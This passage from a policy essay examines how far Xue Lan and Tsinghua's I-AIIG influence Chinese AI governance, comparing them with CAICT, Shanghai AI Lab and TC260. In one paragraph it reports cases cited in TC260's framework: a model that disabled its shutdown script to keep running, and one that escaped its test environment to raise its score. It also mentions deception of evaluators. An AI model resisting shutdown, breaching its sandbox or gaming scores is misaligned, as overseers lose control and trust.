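I-AIIG also published his exchange with the senator as *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). Sanders asked whether the international community had come together to address the threat. Xue Lan replied that it had been trying, but its efforts were fragmented and "not very effective". He gave three reasons: people cannot easily foresee the risks of AI, the technology changes faster than the rules, and geopolitical rivalry keeps the main AI powers apart. He called the idea of an AI race between China and the United States inaccurate, because the companies and countries in front could change.

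Xue Lan's answer about Chinese regulation is the best evidence in the exchange for the view that he represents China. He described a government that acts quickly and corrects its rules later, works with companies, and avoids heavy punishment where a nudge may be enough, except when there is a clear danger to the public interest. An official could have given much the same account. He added that the system "still has weaknesses and problems" but did not name them. In his three published answers, he spoke of "AI risks" in general and did not describe loss of control, though three months later, in *People's Daily*, he called it the most concerning risk. This may be because Sanders had asked him about institutions and policy.

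In Washington, he suggested that the two countries develop "protocols for emergencies". The Shanghai workshop that I-AIIG had co-hosted in July 2025 was about early warning and crisis coordination. Lee reports that in September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The similarity suggests that he may have had some influence, but governments have used hotlines for decades and could have arrived at the idea without him.

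I-AIIG's own diplomacy that year centred on the United Nations. It partnered with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance on the July side event in Geneva. On 23 September it took part in an expert session in New York, "Governing AI in the Real World". I-AIIG lists this as an official affiliate session of Digital@UNGA, held at a United Nations University centre while the General Assembly was meeting, so it was not part of the Assembly's proceedings.

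At the same time, China was building its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li had proposed in July 2025 and which opened in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Two weeks later, in Pekingnology's translation of the *People's Daily* interview, Xue Lan called the idea that it might replace the United Nations in some areas "a complete misconception". He argued that the UN's 193 member states give it the legitimacy to set expectations, so a country that ignores them faces moral condemnation. He added that many issues then need practical action, which the new organisation could help carry out.

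That division of labour makes sense in principle. CnAISDA's launch document had a similar one, with the UN at the centre and the safety institutes doing practical work around it. Xue Lan did not explain what would happen if the two organisations disagreed, or what would stop a body that China initiated from favouring Chinese companies and standards. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026) argues that Beijing's efforts to shape AI norms are "largely self-serving" and aim to export its illiberal values. Xue Lan made his case in a Chinese newspaper, so he was explaining China's diplomacy to readers at home as well as defending it.

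### Whether work abroad changes policy at home

Speaking for China abroad is compatible with influencing it at home, and Singer and colleagues argue that the first can lead to the second. They say Chinese experts encounter an idea in international discussions, adapt it to suit China's interests and promote it at home, without needing a treaty. Their main example is the domestic version of the Seoul commitments, which seventeen Chinese companies signed seven months after AI developers made the originals. Concordia AI reports that when CAICT followed up with the companies, it referred to the risk frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic and encouraged signatories to share their own methods for evaluating risk. This makes it more likely that the Chinese version borrowed from abroad. It put less emphasis than Seoul's on setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so any borrowing was selective.

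The example shows that ideas can travel this way, but it is weak evidence that Xue Lan's group carried them, because CAICT and the industry alliance ran the project and launched it two months before CnAISDA existed. There is stronger evidence that I-AIIG brought foreign ideas directly to Chinese readers, though these concerned regulation in general more than extreme risks. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites papers by the institute's researchers on what China could learn from the European Union's AI Act and from European and American rules on algorithms. Until September 2023 the institute also published a newsletter that summarised foreign think-tank reports. The publication of this work does not show that regulators used it.

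Singer and colleagues also pointed to the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025, two months after the Paris launch. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Singer and colleagues took a speech by Xi Jinping as a sign that the CnAISDA group may be influencing the leadership. The timing is consistent with this, but the Party had already set the goal of supervising AI safety in July 2024. According to Concordia AI, the expert who briefed the Politburo in April was Zheng Nanning rather than Xue Lan, and Zheng, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, had not previously spoken in public about frontier AI safety.

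## Where the views part: influence on policy and place among Chinese institutions

Several institutions besides Xue Lan's advise the Chinese government on AI risk, and some can do things that I-AIIG cannot, such as test a model or write a national standard. His institutes' influence in China depends partly on what they can add.

### I-AIIG and four other institutions

In 2024 Elmgren and Guest named five Chinese institutions as the most promising partners for foreign AI safety institutes. The table shows which of a safety institute's three functions (technical research and evaluations, standards, and international cooperation) each one performed, and the last column adds later developments.

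| Institution | Type | Functions in 2024 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Think tank under the industry ministry | All three | Added frontier risks to its safety benchmark (2026) |
| Shanghai AI Lab | State-backed laboratory | All three | Published a frontier risk framework and test results (2025) |
| Beijing Academy of AI | State-backed laboratory | All three | Placed on the US Entity List (2025) |
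| TC260 | National standards committee for cybersecurity | Standards | Released the third version of its safety framework (2026) |
| I-AIIG | University policy institute | International cooperation | Took part in events in Washington, Geneva and New York (2026) |

CAICT is the most useful comparison because it also does policy research. Its experts contribute to legislation and often publish articles that set out the ministry's view. Some of its former leaders have become government officials. CAICT has also tested AI systems since 2018, and by March 2024 it had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations. Experts told Elmgren and Guest that companies take part largely because a good score helps them sell their products.

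In early 2024 CAICT ran the first round of its AI Safety Benchmark, which put 7,343 questions to eight language models. Most of the twelve categories concerned privacy, bias or offensive content, though one covered dangerous chemicals and another "anti-human tendencies". CAICT measured the share of questions that each model answered accurately and appropriately. A separate safety score also counted refusals as successes, so a model that refused every question would have had a perfect safety score. CAICT has since released a second version that includes frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #26*. CAICT also invited companies to register for a new batch of safety assessments, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports. I-AIIG can tell a regulator how other countries handle a risk, but not whether a particular Chinese model poses it.

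Shanghai AI Lab has moved further into frontier safety. In 2025 it published tests with Concordia AI that covered dangers Chinese evaluators had done little to study, such as strategic deception. AI Frontiers noted that the lab ran them with software from Britain's AI safety institute. In 2026 the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, became chair of a new AI safety working group at TC260. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency response team, a police ministry institute and a security evaluation centre, and none from I-AIIG. I-AIIG's staff could still contribute to the group's work, but TC260 evidently wanted technical and security bodies to lead it.

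That matters because TC260 turns general policy into instructions for companies. Concordia AI expected TC260's 2024 standard on generative AI to guide the security assessments that the 2023 regulations require. TC260 has since proposed eight standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The report proposing them deals mainly with data leaks and similar everyday failures. It also includes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, another Concordia AI newsletter.

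The Beijing Academy is I-AIIG's closest competitor in hosting safety meetings. It holds safety forums at its annual conference and co-hosted the IDAIS meeting at which Xue Lan signed the red lines. But in March 2025 the United States put it on the Entity List, which bars American organisations from transferring technology to it. AI Frontiers predicted that the listing would discourage other contact too. American researchers may therefore find it easier to work with a university policy institute. That would make I-AIIG more valuable as a channel to foreigners but would not increase its influence in Beijing.

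I-AIIG's research is less distinctive than its leaders. Its staff have written about domestic policy as well as diplomacy, including a 2021 comparison of Chinese and foreign approaches to AI ethics and safety, which Xue Lan co-wrote, and a 2022 report on China's algorithm policies. But CAICT also studies foreign rules and makes recommendations for China. I-AIIG is a small institute led by an adviser to the State Council and a former vice foreign minister, and it has a university's freedom to invite foreigners.

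### Concordia AI's rule for key research groups

I-AIIG's absence from Concordia AI's 2024 list of key research groups does not necessarily reflect its importance. Zhou, Ng and Tse thought Chinese interest in the subject was growing, but they set a much higher standard for inclusion, so the list shrank from 13 groups in October 2023 to 11.

A group qualified if at least one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors on three or more papers. The papers appeared between April 2023 and May 2024, and Zhou, Ng and Tse's monthly averages imply a total of roughly 130.

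The threshold applied to individuals, so a laboratory where one professor had guided three papers would qualify over one where three professors had guided two each. The rule favors groups with one very active senior researcher, which are common in computer science. Zhou, Ng and Tse dropped five groups from the earlier list for publishing too little. They merged two Tsinghua groups because Huang Minlie had led the relevant work in both, and added four new groups, including Tsinghua's Natural Language Processing Lab. The new list also included teams at Peking University, Fudan University, Shanghai AI Lab, ByteDance and Microsoft Research Asia.

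Policy research did not count towards the list. Every paper had to study frontier models, and Zhou, Ng and Tse sorted the papers into technical subjects such as alignment, robustness and the detection of dangerous capabilities. To qualify, Xue Lan would have had to be a senior author on three technical papers in about a year. The list is a reasonable guide to who was leading technical research in May 2024, but not to who was advising the government.

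The same edition's section on domestic governance is a fairer test, because policy bodies could appear there and several did. Zhou, Ng and Tse gave a slide to CAICT's report on governing large models and described two expert drafts of a national AI law, one led by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the other by Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law. Representatives of the legislature's legal affairs commission, the internet regulator and two ministries attended a meeting about Zhang's draft. I-AIIG does not appear in the section. Its absence is only mild evidence, because the slides mostly cover just the previous six or seven months, but in that period other scholars had a more visible part in writing Chinese rules.

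### The science ministry's expert committee

Xue Lan's clearest link to a Chinese policy document is through the expert committee he chairs, which advises the Ministry of Science and Technology. In 2021 the committee published *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, asking people to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Singer and colleagues identify this document as the first significant appearance of concern about catastrophic risk in Chinese policy.

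The committee's 2019 governance principles are separate from the 2021 norms, and are easy to confuse with another set of 2019 principles, which Fu Ying helped develop and which called for AI to be safe and controllable. Singer and colleagues connect Xue Lan specifically with the 2021 norms, so those are the better example of his role.

Xue Lan's position as chair does not show how much of the norms he wrote. Zeng Yi, who has warned the UN Security Council about extinction risks, also sits on the committee and could have wanted the clause about human control just as much. The norms also had little influence on the binding rules of the next two years. China regulated recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and then generative AI, and its immediate priority was to control what these systems showed people.

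The idea of human control did remain in official language. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, included it in his aims for AI governance in 2024, and TC260 repeated it in 2026. Xue Lan's committee may have helped establish it, but the idea is so common in China and abroad that officials could have taken it from many other sources.

He also led the drafting of a 2024 paper in which several Chinese institutions described AI safety as a global public good. Singer and colleagues present this as part of his work on frontier safety within China, but they don't connect it to any government decision.

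### Xi's remarks and TC260's framework

Xi Jinping's remarks on AI risk in April 2025 are weaker evidence, because Singer and colleagues only inferred that the CnAISDA group might have influenced them. Xi made them at the Politburo's first session devoted to AI since 2018, according to *AI Safety in China #20*. Xue Lan did not brief the leaders in 2025. Gao Wen, now a member of I-AIIG's academic committee, gave Xi and other leaders a presentation on AI in 2018, two years before I-AIIG existed.

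Xi's words visibly influenced later guidance. The official summary of the session called for systems for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists the same three in the same order, under a principle about preventing loss of control. It also calls for a global governance framework with broad consensus, in almost the same words as a speech at the World AI Conference. That speech appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official statements compiled by MIRI, an American research institute. A similar match between an official text and an earlier proposal by Xue Lan would be much better evidence of his influence than the worries about risk he shares with the drafters.

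They do worry about many of the same risks. The framework describes signs that AI is beginning to improve itself recursively, and raises the possibility that it could develop beyond human prediction and control. Xue Lan had written about the same danger in *People's Daily* about six weeks earlier. The framework also warns that models may deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or gain access to systems without permission. In one example, a model that a user had told to shut down kept working by changing or disabling the shutdown script. In another, a model escaped its test environment and broke into real outside systems to improve its score.

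TC260 attributes these examples to industry reports, so the drafters had sources other than Chinese policy scholars. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guided their work. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of the bodies involved, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the regulator's data and technology centre. It also mentions unnamed research institutes and companies, so I-AIIG could have taken part. Three days after the release, CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quoted experts from the two named bodies and a cybersecurity industry alliance, but nobody from Tsinghua.

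The dates also make it hard to credit Xue Lan's group with introducing these risks to TC260. The committee's generative AI standard, which mentioned deception and self-replication as long-term risks, began as a draft in October 2023, the same month that "Managing AI Risks" and the first IDAIS statement appeared. TC260's first safety framework discussed loss of control and biological weapons in September 2024, five months before CnAISDA's launch. Xue Lan could still have encouraged the committee in private or helped keep these risks on its agenda, but that is only an inference from the public record.

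### Growth and rival advisers

Even if TC260 took Xue Lan's advice, its framework might not force companies to act on it. The framework gives development and safety equal weight in one clause and calls the promotion of innovation the "first priority" in the next. Xue Lan's committee advises the science ministry, whose minister, Yin Hejun, endorsed the slogan "development is the greatest security" in 2024.

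The regulator's rules on generative AI are a clearer case of influence on policy than any involving Xue Lan. The regulator published a restrictive draft in 2023 and relaxed it after companies gave their views. The influence is clearer here because readers can compare the draft with the final text and see that the rules moved in the direction the industry wanted.

Since then the regulator has been slow to add binding rules. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on the 2025 version, describes it as working through TC260's annual updates instead. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, the Cybersecurity Law's clause on AI added no binding duties either. TC260's updates can also be vague about remedies. The 2025 framework warned that criminals could use open-source models to train malicious ones, but the Carnegie Endowment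 (2025) found that its answer was simply to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread. The Geopolitechs commentary adds that academic debates on AI governance "seem to have limited influence on actual policymaking". This applies to Chinese scholars in general, and Xue Lan has better access than most.

CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own in 2025, so it was poorly equipped to fill such gaps. That June, Singer and colleagues wrote that whether it could turn its political standing into domestic policy remained "definitively unanswered".

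Officials could also have heard about frontier risks from people with no obvious connection to Xue Lan's institutes. CAICT warned in November 2023 that loss of control over large models could be catastrophic. Two months later, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, the Development Research Center, wrote about the biological risks of AI. Zhu Songchun spoke about loss of control to delegates of the national political advisory body. In 2025, a Tongji University scholar argued that China should treat existential risk from AI as a matter of national security. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that warnings from researchers at the American company Anthropic also attracted attention in China.

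Some of these channels overlap with Xue Lan's. An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-run international organisation, proposed a framework for frontier risks with the United Nations at its centre. Xue Lan advises the conference's AI committee, and Tang Xinhua, a Tsinghua researcher, contributed to the conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. Xue Lan's influence could therefore be wider than I-AIIG's publications suggest, though the overlap also makes it harder to separate from other people's.

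The advisers share some concerns but disagree about how much priority to give loss of control over artificial general intelligence. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked it medium to low because it was unlikely in the near term. The think tank is almost certainly CAICT, and ChinAI translated its November 2025 safety report. Xue Lan, however, called loss of control the most concerning risk, and in September 2026 TC260 made preventing it one of the framework's five principles.

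Official guidance had moved closer to his view than to CAICT's, although TC260 was mainly concerned with agents, while CAICT had discussed systems further in the future. The change could reflect his advice, but a simpler explanation is the official reaction to OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. Several government agencies issued warnings about it in early 2026, and *AI Safety in China #26* says it led to a surge of official attention to agent safety.

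### What would settle the question

Drafting records would be the best evidence of influence on policy. If I-AIIG made a proposal in a written submission and a later official draft adopted it, that would show influence even if the final wording changed. The institute's name in a document's acknowledgements would prove that it took part, but not what it contributed.

Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of influence. By August 2024, CAICT's benchmark had a category called "bottom lines and red lines", which sounds like the statement Xue Lan signed in Beijing, but the category tests for politically sensitive and illegal content.

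Without drafting records, the most convincing evidence of the group's influence would be a rule that matched one of its more unusual proposals. The demand for human control is too common to trace to anyone. The proposal to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety is easier to trace, because other prominent Chinese supporters of a spending minimum asked for much less. If a Chinese ministry adopted the one-third figure, the most likely sources would be the article that Xue Lan co-wrote and the IDAIS statements.

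A binding test for self-improvement would have more effect on safety. The government could require companies to measure how far a model can improve itself without human help, and to stop development if the result exceeds a set level. A regulator could then enforce one of the Beijing red lines. To credit Xue Lan or I-AIIG with the test, a researcher would still need to show that their proposals included it before anyone else's did, and that an earlier official draft left it out.
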